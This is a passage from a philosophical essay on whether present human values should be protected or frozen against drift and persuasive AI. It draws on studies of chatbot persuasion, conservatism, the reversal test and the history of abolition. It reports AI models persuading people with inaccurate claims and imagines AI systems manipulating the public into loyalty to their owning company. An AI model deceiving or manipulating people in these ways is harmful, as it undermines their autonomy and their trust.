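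He therefore asked whether people would give up the belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it. They might first notice that they only think the system is just because its teachers said so. Then they might notice that those teachers have authority only if the system is just. Finally, they might see that the teachers would have sincerely said the same thing whether or not it was true. By contrast, a geography teacher has no obvious motive to invent rivers, and her lessons suggest how pupils could check that the rivers exist.

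Williams knew that the result of the test depends on the standards people use. Almost every belief passes if they judge its history entirely by their current beliefs, and using an outsider's standards just reproduces the outsider's opinion. He wanted people to start from their own beliefs and revise those beliefs as they went. Prinz and Rossi suspect that he was also relying on a moral ideal of autonomy, which his theory of politics was supposed to do without. Someone who rejected that ideal might not care whether rulers had planted the belief.

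The table applies these three tests to the influences that usually come up in this debate. Nobody has put the questions to a representative sample of people, so the answers are judgements about typical cases.

| Influence | Can the person steer or stop it? | Would she disown the value on learning how she got it? | Does the value justify the power that instilled it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | No | Rarely for love of one's children, more often for hostility to outsiders | No, because natural selection has no authority to defend |
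| Parenting | Hardly at all in infancy, much more in adolescence | Usually not, unless the parents were cruel or deceitful | Sometimes, as when parents teach that children must never question them |
| State schooling | Only a little, because attendance is compulsory | Rarely for a love of novels, often for contempt that served a dictator | Often, when the lessons concern loyalty to the state |
| Advertising | Usually, though it is hard to avoid altogether | Sometimes, as with a preference for lighter skin | Seldom directly, because most advertisers want sales |
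| Persuasive AI | Easily in one conversation, less so if she relies on the system every day | Perhaps, if it deceived her or hid its purpose | Yes, if its owner uses it to win support for its own power |

Evolution does worst on the first question, yet hardly anyone regards it as a manipulator. Carlsmith's distinction explains why. Steering requires values to steer by, and evolution and the earliest years of parenting helped to provide people's first ones. Ammann's test becomes useful once someone has values of her own that another person or a machine might change against her will.

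### Nine minutes with a chatbot

The best evidence on AI persuasion concerns political opinions. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models, and rated the statements again. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a particular side on one of 707 issues. They measured the effect by comparing these participants with others who had no persuasive conversation.

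A 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and talking with the model for an average of nine minutes moved them about 3 points further. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later, which is a lot for such a short conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation made AI only slightly more persuasive, although many people fear that AI will persuade by finding each person's weak spot. Giving models information about participants, including their initial views and, in some versions, their age, gender and party, added 0.43 points on average. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points to the effect of a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Training models to persuade also helped, especially with openly available ones. In one such method, a second model scored at least twelve possible replies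 at each turn and chose the one it predicted would persuade best.

The team also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still receive their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. Freedom to leave is not a sufficient test of whether influence is acceptable, because someone who changes her mind over an invented statistic doesn't understand what is happening to her and would probably change it back if she found out.

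*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study published in *Nature* in which more than 2,000 people talked with a chatbot that favoured one of two 2024 American presidential candidates, Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris.

None of this shows that AI changed anyone's values. If a chatbot tells a man that nuclear power kills fewer people than coal, and he comes to favour it for that reason, he still cares about people's lives as much as before. Models persuaded best when they supplied information, so much of the measured change may be of this kind. People in the *Deflecting the Value Compass* experiment did answer questions about their priorities, but the results also left open whether their values had changed.

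These results are also hard to compare with older influences. The effects of Nazi schooling were still visible after half a century, but the children had spent years in those schools. Nobody has measured how years of daily conversation with a persuasive AI would affect someone's values. More capable models now exist than those in the *Science* experiments, and the team estimated that a tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model adds about 1.6 points to its effect.

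### What AI changes, and which present values fail

Influences can differ in kind. Forming a person who has no settled values yet is different from replacing the values of someone who has them, and influence that would lose its hold if the person understood it is different from influence that would survive. The boundaries are blurred, since children acquire settled values gradually and people often understand only part of what has influenced them. But two cases connected by a series of small steps can still be different, as a newborn and a forty-year-old are.

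By these standards, both AI and older influences can be manipulative or not. An AI tutor that explains both sides of an argument and encourages a pupil to check its claims is a better influence than a Nazi schoolteacher. The objector is right that AI needn't bring a new kind of influence, but it doesn't follow that all AI influence would be acceptable or that older manipulation was.

AI may change how much influence a few people have, how quickly they can use it and how much it costs them. Lewis was grateful that Plato and John Locke never had the power to produce exactly the kind of people their theories of education called for, and Carlsmith agrees. A dictator who wants to change what children value needs thousands of teachers, and some of them will skip the worst lessons. The developer of a popular AI system can change how it talks to everyone by retraining it. In one experiment by Hackenburg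 and colleagues, two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, though apparently only the later stages of their training were different.

These are differences of degree, but they can affect how well an influence meets the tests. A voter who hears one party's propaganda can usually hear another party's too. If she gets her news, advice and company from a single AI system, she has fewer ways to notice what it is doing and more to lose by leaving. Hayek's reply to Galbraith relied on competition between producers, so it would largely hold if many competitors controlled persuasive AI, but not if a single system dominated.

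The tests also count against some current values. Contempt for Jews that came from a Nazi classroom fails Williams's test, because the regime taught it partly to justify its own power. So does the willing submission of women to men, if Mill was right about how men secured it. The trust in officials that Chinese students learned from their new textbooks is similarly suspect. But that trust is more a belief than a value, and a student who has dealt with honest officials may have good reason to keep it. A preference for lighter skin fails Christman's test for anyone who would disown it on learning how cosmetics companies had encouraged it. Love for one's children and a taste for Austen will usually pass these tests.

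Someone who wants to protect present values from manipulation therefore has a reason not to protect all of them. Freezing present values also does badly on Ammann's test, because people born after the freeze couldn't slow, stop or redirect what it did to their values. Supporters of a freeze can reply that those people would be like Bob, whose creator gave him values without overwriting any. That reply addresses how they would get their values, but not what would happen if some of them later wanted to change.

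## Why would an anti-realist stand by values known to be accidents?

An anti-realist can admit that her values are accidents and still defend them. With a different ancestry, religion or schooling, she would probably have cared about different things. But she needs some standard to judge what she does care about, and any standard she uses will be another of her values, with its own history. The same is true of the objector and of anyone who wants to replace her values. If lacking a neutral starting point is a fault, every set of values has it, so it can't show that present values are worse than others.

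The objector can still call it arbitrary to favour one accidental set over the others. Whether that is right depends on what "arbitrary" means.

### Two senses of "arbitrary"

A man who can rescue only one of two drowning children rescues his daughter. No argument would convince every possible mind that he chose correctly, because a creature that cared nothing for children would be unmoved. If a choice is arbitrary whenever it lacks a reason that every possible mind would accept, his was arbitrary. But by his own values, her being his daughter was an excellent reason to save her.

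Years later, the same man writes a will that leaves one of his two daughters twice as much money as the other. He believes that parents should treat their children equally, and he can't name any difference between them that would justify this. His choice is arbitrary in a more damaging sense, because he has no reason for it by his own standards. If someone pointed this out, he would have to change either the will or his belief about equal treatment.

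For most anti-realists, every choice between basic values is arbitrary in the first sense, including the choice to let values drift. The objector therefore has to show that favouring present values is arbitrary in the second sense, by finding something the supporter of a freeze already accepts that counts against it. The history of human values usually shows only that people could have valued other things and that no neutral judge ranks the alternatives, which establishes arbitrariness in the first sense. Barnett's appeal to impartiality would work against someone who believes in impartiality between all valuers, but not against the man who rescued his daughter.

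Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, finds a similar gap in economics. Status quo bias is a disposition to prefer some state of affairs because it is the current one. Many economists call this irrational, but many also hold a subjective theory of preference, on which people have reasons for a preference only when it helps them satisfy other preferences. The philosopher Derek Parfit calls a preference for one thing over another arbitrary when no facts about the two things count in favour of it. Subjectivists can't use this definition, because they don't believe that facts about things by themselves count in favour of preferences.

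They might define arbitrariness without mentioning reasons, perhaps by calling a preference arbitrary when it relies on an unnatural distinction. An example is a wish to collect emeralds that are either green and observed before the year 3000 or blue and observed after it. Nebel replies with the example of Negative Nancy, whose greatest aim is to count negatively charged particles. Negative charge is a perfectly natural property in physics, yet her aim seems just as arbitrary. A preference for the present also isn't especially unnatural. "Now" picks out a time in much the way that "I" picks out a person, and few people think it irrational to want one's own life to go well.

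A subjectivist could accept that Nancy's aim is odd but not irrational. The subjectivist would then have even less reason to condemn someone who favours the values of 2026 because he and his friends live by them.

### Why there is nowhere else to stand

Eliezer Yudkowsky reached this view after trying the alternative. In a 2008 essay, he recalls learning about evolutionary psychology as a teenager and deciding that evolution had distorted his feelings and that he should correct them. He distrusted the wish to be generous in ways that friends would admire, or to help only one's own family or nation. But he kept the wish to help people in general, although natural selection explains that too. He now thinks he had picked a principle that appealed to him and seemed simple, and had overlooked that its appeal and his taste for simplicity also had evolutionary causes. If he had distrusted everything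 that evolved, he would have had to distrust his own sense that an evolved feeling needs correcting.

In another essay from that year, Yudkowsky borrows a dialogue by Lewis Carroll. A tortoise accepts some premises and agrees that they imply a conclusion, but won't accept the conclusion. Achilles asks him to grant a further premise, that anyone who accepts all this must accept the conclusion. The tortoise grants it and still refuses. Adding more premises won't help, because the tortoise lacks the habit of drawing conclusions, and a premise can't give him that habit. Yudkowsky thinks caring works the same way. A mind that believes it would be right to pull a toddler off a railway track will do nothing unless such beliefs move it to act.

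The comparison explains why justification has to start somewhere. It doesn't show that any starting point will do, because every mind that reasons must draw conclusions, but minds that reason equally well might care about very different things. Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard dispute this last point, holding that anyone who reasons about what to do is thereby committed to certain basic moral duties. If they are right, a supporter of a freeze could defend the values that follow from those duties, though the rest would still be accidents.

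In *Coming to Terms with Contingency*, Street (2012) defends a rival view called Humean constructivism. On this view, what someone has reason to do depends on the values she starts with and what follows from them, given the facts. Reasoning alone commits her to very little. Humans have similar reasons because they share a nature that could have been different. Street accepts the uncomfortable consequence that a perfectly consistent Caligula who valued torture above everything else would have conclusive reason to torture people.

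A Humean constructivist can criticise any one of her values using the others. But if she set them all aside to ask whether the whole set was correct, she would have no standard left to judge it by. Her question would then have no answer, which does not mean that her values are incorrect.

Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice*, finds the same confusion in people who feel that human life is absurd because the universe is so large. He thinks they treat the lack of any test of cosmic importance as if humans had failed one. Human beings matter to us, though not to the cosmos, and Williams thinks people need mean no more than this when they put other humans first. He imagines benevolent aliens, with long experience of running peaceful societies, who offer to remove our prejudices painlessly, along with some of our cultural peculiarities, because these cause instability. Some humans would want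 to cooperate and others would resist. Williams thinks the only question left to ask the cooperators is "Which side are you on?" if they insist on justifying every human attachment from outside human life.

Williams's defence of favouring humans will appeal to anyone who wants to protect present values from a persuasive AI, but it does little to justify protecting those values from their own descendants. He distinguishes favouring humans from racism and sexism partly on the grounds that women and people of colour can demand a justification for how others treat them, whereas animals never will. People born after present values were frozen could demand one. They would also be human, so loyalty to humanity gives no obvious reason to put an earlier generation's values ahead of theirs.

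### Defending a value for what it is about

An anti-realist can give reasons for valuing kindness other than that it happens to be one of her values. Simon Blackburn, an expressivist, holds that moral claims express attitudes rather than describe independent moral facts. He denies that this would make cruelty to dogs fine if everyone came to enjoy it. He argues that anyone who says it would be fine is making a moral claim, which expresses the attitude that cruelty is wrong only while people dislike it. Most of us have no such attitude. When asked why it is wrong to kick a dog, we mention the dog's pain, not our own feelings or how they evolved.

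This answers the charge of arbitrariness better than "Which side are you on?" does, because it gives a reason that doesn't depend on the date or on whose value it is. The anti-realist wants people to go on being kind to dogs because dogs can suffer, and for the same reason she may want them to care far more about pigs than they do now. So she has a case for protecting kindness, and perhaps for extending it, but not for protecting all the values people hold this decade.

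Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on anti-realism for the Effective Altruism Forum, also thinks that what people care about can matter just as much if realism is false. He describes morality as "real" but under-defined, meaning that some moral questions have several defensible answers and thoughtful people may settle them differently. He warns that someone can stay so passive that she never forms definite values, or can form convictions before she knows enough about the alternatives. Freezing present values would make convictions that were formed too early permanent.

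### Cherishing what already exists

Conservatives offer a reason to favour existing values even over better ones. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) describes and begins to defend a bias towards keeping what is of value, even when something of greater value could replace it. People can value a thing for being that particular thing, or for its special relation to them, and not only for how much value it contains. Nebel gives the example of Job, whose children die and who later receives ten more. Job would be a strange father if he thought the new children made up for the loss.

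Nebel applies the principle to practices and traditions as well as to people and paintings, so it could cover a way of life built on hospitality, for example, even if another would be slightly better. This answers the objector because people already live by existing values and would lose something if those values disappeared, even if they are just as accidental as merely possible ones.

But the principle protects only valuable things. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road without any expense or disruption, by reversing the signs and giving drivers vivid memories of driving on the right. Many people would say Parliament has no reason to prefer the left just because it is the current side. If existence alone doesn't justify keeping a traffic rule, it doesn't justify keeping contempt for a minority either. And the reason to preserve valuable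 things can be outweighed, for example by the good a change would do.

An anti-realist also can't simply borrow Cohen's principle, because Nebel presents it as part of an objective theory, on which people have a reason to preserve valuable things whatever they happen to want. She can say that she, like many others, cherishes existing things in this way, and that this gives her a reason by her own standards, but someone who never felt such attachments would not share that reason.

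Sass (2021) argues in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that people who judge actions by their results can explain many of Cohen's examples without his principle if they count features such as historical significance as part of a thing's value. An ancient tradition of hospitality might then deserve protection, while an attitude that spread last year would deserve little.

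Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, traces the reason to psychology. People become attached to things that are part of their lives, and breaking those attachments hurts. This is a good reason not to uproot the values of living people, but a much weaker reason to fix in advance the values of people not yet born. Attitudes can change because younger people replace older ones, as in Germany, and someone who grows up with different attitudes has no attachment to break. Her grandparents may be sad about the change, and that matters, but it is hardly enough to justify binding all later generations.

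### The reversal test

People who say they cherish the present may just be afraid of change. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites, as evidence of status quo bias, a study that asked Californian electricity customers to choose between combinations of price and reliability. One group already had a much more reliable supply than the other. In that group, 60.2% preferred to keep their service and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable one. In the other group, 58.3% preferred to keep their service and only 5.8% chose the more reliable one. It is unlikely that most people in both groups already had the service that suited them best.

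Bostrom and Ord propose a way to detect this bias. Their main example is the view that it would be bad to raise human intelligence, even by a medically safe method. Most people who hold this view would presumably also think it bad to lower intelligence. They must then believe the present level is better than slightly higher or lower levels. Since intelligence could have settled at many other levels, this is unlikely without some special explanation. Anyone who can't supply one has reason to suspect that they prefer the present level only because it is familiar.

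The same test applies to a proposed change of values. Suppose a woman opposes anything that would make people care more about farm animals. If she would also oppose a change that made them care less, she has to explain why the present level of concern is the right one. She could point to the burden of changing farms and diets, or say that she knows roughly how a society with present values behaves and can't predict what a very different one would do. These are reasonable answers, but they count mostly against large, sudden changes, and the burden of changing would not justify keeping the present level of concern forever.

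She also has an answer that isn't available in the case of intelligence. Suppose she counts an animal's suffering at 0.1 of the same suffering in a human. By that standard, people who count it at 0.2 make too many sacrifices for animals, and people who count it at 0.05 make too few. So she will think 0.1 is best, just as she would have thought 0.3 was best if she had counted it at 0.3. There is no coincidence to explain, because she is judging her weighting by that same weighting.

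If this answer were always available, the test could never detect a bias about values. But many people don't think their present values are exactly right. Someone who eats bacon with a bad conscience may believe that she and everyone else should care more about pigs. If she still opposes every change in how much people care about them, she fails the reversal test by her own standards. So the test can show that a preference for present values is arbitrary in the damaging sense, but only for people who already doubt those values.

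Cohen's principle helps her somewhat. Nebel points out that a change in either direction may destroy something valuable that exists now, so it can be rational to oppose both. He calls this a partial rescue, because the reasons for a change may still be stronger. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they missed a way for people who favour the status quo to meet its burden of proof.

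### From keeping one's values to fixing everyone's

An anti-realist who wants to go on caring about what she cares about, and to resist a machine that would talk her out of it, doesn't need a neutral justification. But a freeze also makes her values unchangeable and imposes them on other people. To get that far, she needs at least four more premises:

1. What she cares about requires later people to share her values.
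2. Making those values permanent serves them better than teaching, argument and example would.
3. None of her other values gives her a stronger reason to leave later people free.
4. Present people agree closely enough for there to be one set of values to fix, or some of them may overrule the rest.

Only some values require later people to hold them. A woman who cares about children's health wants later children to be healthy. If medicine abolished childhood disease, she would get much of what she wants even if people stopped thinking about the subject. But someone who values friendship for its own sake needs later people to value it too, because nobody can have friends without caring about them.

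Making the woman's values permanent also might not serve them. If she has misunderstood what she cares about, or if circumstances change in ways she can't foresee, a freeze will stop later people from putting things right. She might accept that risk to preserve kindness, but it would be odd to accept it for every detail of her present outlook, especially when she could write books, bring up children and campaign for what she believes in without making anything irreversible.

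Many people also value open-mindedness. They hope their grandchildren will see through prejudices that they themselves can't detect, as they did with some of their own grandparents' prejudices. For them, freezing present values would violate those values. A supporter of the freeze could let beliefs about facts change and fix only people's ultimate aims, but this won't satisfy someone who hopes that later generations will improve on her aims too. That hope is one of her values, so the argument that all evaluation starts from one's own values counts against the freeze.

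Hanson may be right that a great many other people are confident about which values are best and would like to protect them from competition, but they are confident about different values. A devout Catholic and a secular liberal may each have a good reason, by their own lights, to want their own values made permanent, and each then has an equally good reason to stop the other from achieving this. Bushnell (2022) makes a related point about political conservatism. Because people and their practices can conflict, people tend to value existing institutions differently, so a bias towards the status quo can't be a general justification for keeping them.

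One option would be to preserve only the values nearly everyone shares, such as love for one's children and a dislike of pain. This is much more modest than freezing present values, and it would leave out most of what people argue about. Another would be to preserve the present mixture, with roughly today's proportions of Catholics, liberals and everyone else. But hardly anyone values that mixture for its own sake, since each group would like more people to share its views. The groups might still agree to freeze the proportions because each is afraid of losing, but people not yet born, whom the freeze would bind for longest, could take no part in the agreement.

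## Would the same defence protect a slaveholder's values, or a manipulated successor's?

Suppose that in 1800 a Jamaican planter had found a way to make all later generations share his values. He could have given the anti-realist's defence, that he had only his own standards to judge by, and that by those standards a world without slavery would be worse. If the anti-realist may stand by her values because they are her own, it seems that the planter may do the same.

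People whose values have not formed yet could also use this defence. Suppose AI systems spend thirty years persuading people that loyalty to the company that runs the systems matters more than friendship. By 2056 everyone sincerely believes this, wants to make it permanent, and can defend it by saying everything the planter said.

According to this reply, a defence available at every date gives no reason to pick one date over another. The anti-realist can't dismiss the reply by pointing out that nobody has a neutral standard, because it doesn't require one.

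### Was abolition bound to happen?

MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that abolition was contingent, meaning that history could easily have gone differently. If he is right, a supporter of freezing present values would have more trouble separating the planter's case from ours by claiming that people were bound to reject slavery once they had thought about it for long enough. On that claim, the planter was trying to stop a correction that benefits people today.

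The organised campaign against the British slave trade began in the late 1780s with a small group in London, as Wyman-McCarthy (2023) recounts in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*. Petitions and a boycott of slave-grown sugar soon followed. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution then stalled the campaign, so a freeze in 1800 would have come when the campaign was weak. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed the act that ended slavery in most of the empire.

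The best-known argument that slavery was doomed comes from the historian Eric Williams, who held in 1944 that Britain gave it up because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were spreading. Later research undermined the claim about profits. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, whose book *Moral Capital* MacAskill relies on, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he could not think of any slaveholders in the Americas who abandoned slavery because it was no longer profitable. MacAskill adds that abolition was expensive. The price of sugar in Britain rose by about half, and the government paid slave owners £20 million, equal to 40% of its annual spending.

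Other historians, such as David Eltis, think that liberal ideas about equal rights made abolition very likely whatever the economics. MacAskill sees some merit in this but points out that liberal societies have tolerated forced labour for long periods, for example in prisons and conscript armies. Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, complains that MacAskill neglects slave revolts, the American Civil War, earlier antislavery thinkers and the many cultures that did without slavery. Schliesser doesn't draw this conclusion, but if opposition to slavery had many independent sources, it was more likely to win eventually, whatever happened to a few activists in London.

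Brown acknowledges that nobody can prove or disprove claims about what would have happened, and he has stated his own view with varying confidence. On the podcast, he called the changes that ended slavery very unlikely. In the magazine interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he declines to go that far, but says that abolition wasn't a natural part of modernisation and that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century.

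Even the cautious version is enough for the comparison with 1800. If slavery could have lasted that much longer, people today oppose it partly through luck, and freezing values then might well have kept it going. But if general moral progress didn't bring about abolition, the objector can't assume that values will improve when people leave them open. Even if abolition was inevitable, it needn't have been a moral correction. If machines had made slavery unprofitable, slaveholders might have given it up without discovering any mistake in their values.

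### Every date prefers its own freeze

The scores in this table are invented. People at each date give 10 to freezing their own values, 4 to freezing those of an adjacent date, and 1 to freezing those of any more distant date.

| People judging | Freeze the values of 1800 | Freeze the values of 1900 | Freeze the values of 2000 | Freeze the values of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
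| 1900 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 2000 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 2100 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Total for the first three dates | 15 | 18 | 15 | not counted |
| Total for all four dates | 16 | 19 | 19 | 16 |

Everyone ranks their own freeze first. If we ask people which values to fix, their answer tells us only when they lived.

If we add up the scores, the winner depends on which dates we include, and there is no obvious place to start or stop. With 1800, 1900 and 2000, the values of 1900 win, but only because they have a neighbour on each side. If we include 2100 as well, 1900 ties with 2000. If we then leave out 1800, 2000 wins with 18. Adding also assumes that scores from different centuries are comparable and that every date should count equally, which an anti-realist need not accept.

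### Judging every date by one's own values

She can refuse to add up the scores and instead judge every freeze by her own values. By those values, a freeze in 1800 would have been a catastrophe because of what it would have done to the people the planter owned. She accepts that he would have disagreed. Her position is consistent, and she handles other moral disagreements the same way.

But then she can't defend her own freeze by saying that people are entitled to make their values last, because that would entitle the planter too. She has to defend particular values, such as kindness, for their content, and the fact that people hold them in 2026 adds nothing to that defence.

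The objector may ask whether she is glad that nobody froze values in 1800. She is, but this doesn't show that the planter would have been mistaken by his own standards. Carlsmith makes this point about the ancient Greeks. Nearly everyone is glad that history didn't produce people with different values, and even people who had somehow come to love suffering would be glad of this.

It is also unclear how far "her own values" extend. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* describes, without endorsing, a line of thought that starts from the fear that small differences in values become disastrous when someone has enough power to remake the universe. On this view, she has reason to distrust AI systems, then other people, and then herself next year, since reading a book or falling in love might change her slightly. She could trust only her present self. Hardly anyone wants to go that far. But if she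 can tolerate her neighbour's values, which already differ from hers, she needs to explain why she can't tolerate similar differences in her great-granddaughter.

### Whether slaveholders failed by their own standards

Another answer is that the planter's values were open to criticism that he should have accepted. In the 1770s, American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery, while the British blamed American planters. Brown sees guilty consciences on both sides, because people don't blame each other for something they think is blameless. Slaveholders also relied on doubtful factual claims, such as the claim that their captives had been taken in a just war, so enslaving them had spared their lives. In the second half of the eighteenth century, critics increasingly treated this as a convenient fiction.

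If the planter valued justice and defended slavery only because he believed such claims, preserving his ultimate values wouldn't necessarily have protected slavery. His heirs could have kept his concern for justice, learned the facts, and freed everyone.

However, people can live with this kind of inconsistency for a long time. Brown notes that many people who learned about the slave trade were horrified and did nothing, and that Christian theologians defended slavery for well over a thousand years. A planter who valued hierarchy for its own sake might not have been inconsistent. Like Street's Caligula, he could have known all the facts and still wanted the same things.

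Criticising slaveholders by their own standards also raises a problem for a freeze today, because some present practices may fail by present standards too. Brown compares slavery to eating meat, which he thinks people know is cruel but keep doing because it is normal. If he is right, a freeze might preserve such practices along with whatever values people use to excuse them.

The planter's defence has a more basic weakness that doesn't depend on his conscience. The people he owned lived in 1800 too. Many enslaved people ran away or rebelled, and in 1791 those in the French colony of Saint-Domingue began the revolution that created Haiti. If people may stand by their own values, enslaved people could stand by theirs. The planter needed a further argument for fixing his values rather than theirs, and a supporter of freezing "present human values" needs one wherever people disagree today.

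### Successors who approve of the change

Nobody in the imagined world of 2056 disagrees about loyalty to the company, so this last reply doesn't apply. People there approve of their new value, just as Bob approved of conspiracy theories after the system converted him. Asking people whether they endorse their values therefore can't distinguish protected values from implanted ones.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), quoted in Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016), describes a similar case within one life. A young Russian with socialist ideals expects to inherit large estates and signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind, and asks her to regard the man he would then be as a corrupted later self. Years later, after his ideals have faded, he asks her to consent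 to revoking the document.

In Parfit's story, a young Russian who plans to give his land to the peasants makes his wife promise to hold him to the plan even if he later changes his mind. When he does, asking whether he endorses his values can't settle what she should do, because he endorsed his values at both ages. She thinks that the man she promised no longer exists and that the older man can't release her. By the same reasoning, a wife whose young husband made her promise never to let him free his serfs should keep that promise. This reasoning protects whichever ideals came first, so it can't show which ideals deserve protection. Both wives at least made a promise, whereas people born after human values were frozen would have promised nothing.

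An anti-realist can still object to the values of 2056 because the company deceived people to win their loyalty, or because a life with less friendship is worse by her standards. Those are good objections, but neither relies on her values having come first.

### Restraint and bargains across time

If every generation has an equal claim to freeze its values, perhaps none should do so. *What we owe the past* (Chen, 2022) makes a related case for respecting the preferences of past generations after they have died. One reason it gives is acausal trade, in which parties who can't communicate or influence each other cooperate because they expect others who reason similarly to do the same. In this case, we would honour our ancestors' values and expect our descendants to honour ours.

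The first three dates in the table show how such a bargain might work. Suppose the generations living at those dates are equally likely to gain the power to freeze values, and nobody knows which will. The average score from a freeze is then 5 for the people of 1800 and 2000, and 6 for those of 1900. If they all scored a world without a freeze at 7, they would agree to forbid freezing. But a generation that has the power knows it does, and can get 10 by breaking the agreement. Its ancestors can't punish it, and its descendants won't be able to undo the freeze. Children may learn to respect the old by seeing their parents do so, but this is ordinary influence and works only if the children see it.

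Honouring past values can also harm people. A comment on the forum post *Acausal normalcy* asks what we would owe ancestors who valued monogamy. If they valued it only because it limited disease, we could respect their aims by using modern medicine. If they valued it for its own sake, a bargain to honour past values might require us to keep it, which could mean favouring powerful people of the past over weaker people alive today. That bargain would also have served the planter. An agreement that nobody will freeze values is much more attractive because it doesn't require anyone to obey him.

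Restraint isn't neutral, though. Carlsmith points out that if one group declines to influence the future, chance, natural selection and other people will still shape it, and it isn't obvious that their influence is more legitimate. The best argument for restraint is probably that every generation can live by its own values in its own time, but only one can fix the values of all later generations, which is unfair. An anti-realist who cares about fairness between generations therefore has a reason not to help freeze values, but this reason would not persuade someone who doesn't care about it.

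### Waiting for cleaner values

The lack of a pristine baseline gives the objector no reason to expect that waiting will produce cleaner values. If present values have no special claim because unendorsed influences shaped them, the same will be true of the values of people in 2126, who will also have had parents, schools and advertisers, and probably AI systems as well. Someone who fears persuasive AI may even expect later values to be less clean, and conclude that it would be better to freeze values now.

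There may be other reasons to wait. In a review titled *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, Stein says MacAskill argues for leaving choices open because future generations will probably have greater insight. A realist can take this to include insight into moral truth, but an anti-realist can count only on later people knowing more facts and having seen more of how different ways of living turn out.

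### Would ordinary drift lose as much as AI?

How much she would lose by waiting depends on how much values would change anyway. Hanson (2023), in *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, expects them to change enormously even without AI. He argues that cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold within about a century. Our descendants would then soon have values very different from ours, perhaps while we were still alive and less powerful than they were.

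Hanson uses this argument against singling out AI. But as Carlsmith notes, someone who accepts it and still wants the future to go well by present standards has reason to try to control human descendants too. A supporter of a freeze could therefore welcome Hanson's argument.

Critics doubt that the two losses are comparable. One commenter on Hanson's post points out that he doesn't clearly list the death of all humans as a difference between the two scenarios. Hanson accepts that a sudden takeover by a single AI would be less likely to preserve the property rights of obsolete humans, but he thinks rapid human change wouldn't guarantee their safety either.

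People also disagree about whether preventing an AI disaster matters less if drift would ruin the future later. A ten-year-old should jump out of the way of a car even if she will be a very different person at thirty. Hanson's allies can reply that a woman of ninety is a better comparison, because she will die fairly soon anyway. The child is the better comparison if our descendants would merely have different interests and customs, but not if they would care about nothing we value.

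The period since 1800 offers some evidence for the first possibility. People in Jamaica and Britain stopped defending slavery but went on loving their children and valuing friendship. However, this is weak evidence of what would happen if values changed fifty times faster.

### Does irreversibility break the tie?

A generation that waits can still freeze values later, but nobody can reverse the decision once it is made. MacAskill thinks this matters a great deal. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes a passage saying that if some values will become permanent anyway, we should push for open-minded and exploratory ones, but that removing the risk of lock-in would be better still.

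Waiting can be irreversible too. If people in 2100 no longer care about friendship, they could still freeze the values of 2000, but they won't want to. Waiting would keep humanity's options open, but the people who care about friendship would lose their chance to protect it. In the table, people in 2000 give freezing their own values a score of 10, but they give waiting only 4 if the people of 2100 then freeze the values of 2100 instead.

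Doubt about her own values can change this calculation. Suppose she thinks there is a probability *p* that her present values contain a grave mistake by her own standards, such as a prejudice she would be ashamed of if she saw it clearly. Let a freeze score 10 if there is no such mistake and −20 if there is, and let waiting score 4 either way. These numbers are invented too. The expected score of a freeze is

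10(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 10 − 30*p*

This is less than 4 when *p* is greater than 0.2, so she should wait if she thinks the chance of a grave mistake is more than one in five. A planter who was certain of his values would have set *p* at zero and frozen them. Irreversibility gives people who doubt themselves a reason to wait, and the history of slavery is a good reason for doubt. But an argument from irreversibility can't persuade someone who has no doubts, or who thinks that waiting would be even more dangerous.

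Keeping the question open may also require someone to stop others from closing it. Hanson warns in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that a central authority powerful enough to do this, or to limit competition between countries, might itself lock in everyone's values. A generation that decided to wait would have to limit that authority's power too.

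## Would it be less arbitrary to protect reflection instead of present values?

Someone who doubts some of her own values, but doesn't trust chance or a persuasive AI to improve them, might instead protect the values people would hold if they thought carefully and knew the facts, an approach philosophers call idealisation. Or she might protect people's ability to change their minds well, whatever values they end up with. Both proposals seem to avoid favouring present values merely because people hold them now. Contempt learned in a Nazi classroom, for example, would get no protection unless it survived careful thought.

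### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

The philosopher Richard Brandt developed a version of idealisation in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), meant to criticise desires using only facts and logic. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, a person repeatedly brings the facts relevant to a desire to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy, though it needs no therapist. He excluded evaluative language, the prestige of a speaker, rewards, punishments and artificially induced moods, because any of these could introduce someone else's values. He considered a desire irrational if it would not survive this process, and rational otherwise. Brandt proposed that moral philosophers could then talk about what is rationally desired instead of what is good.

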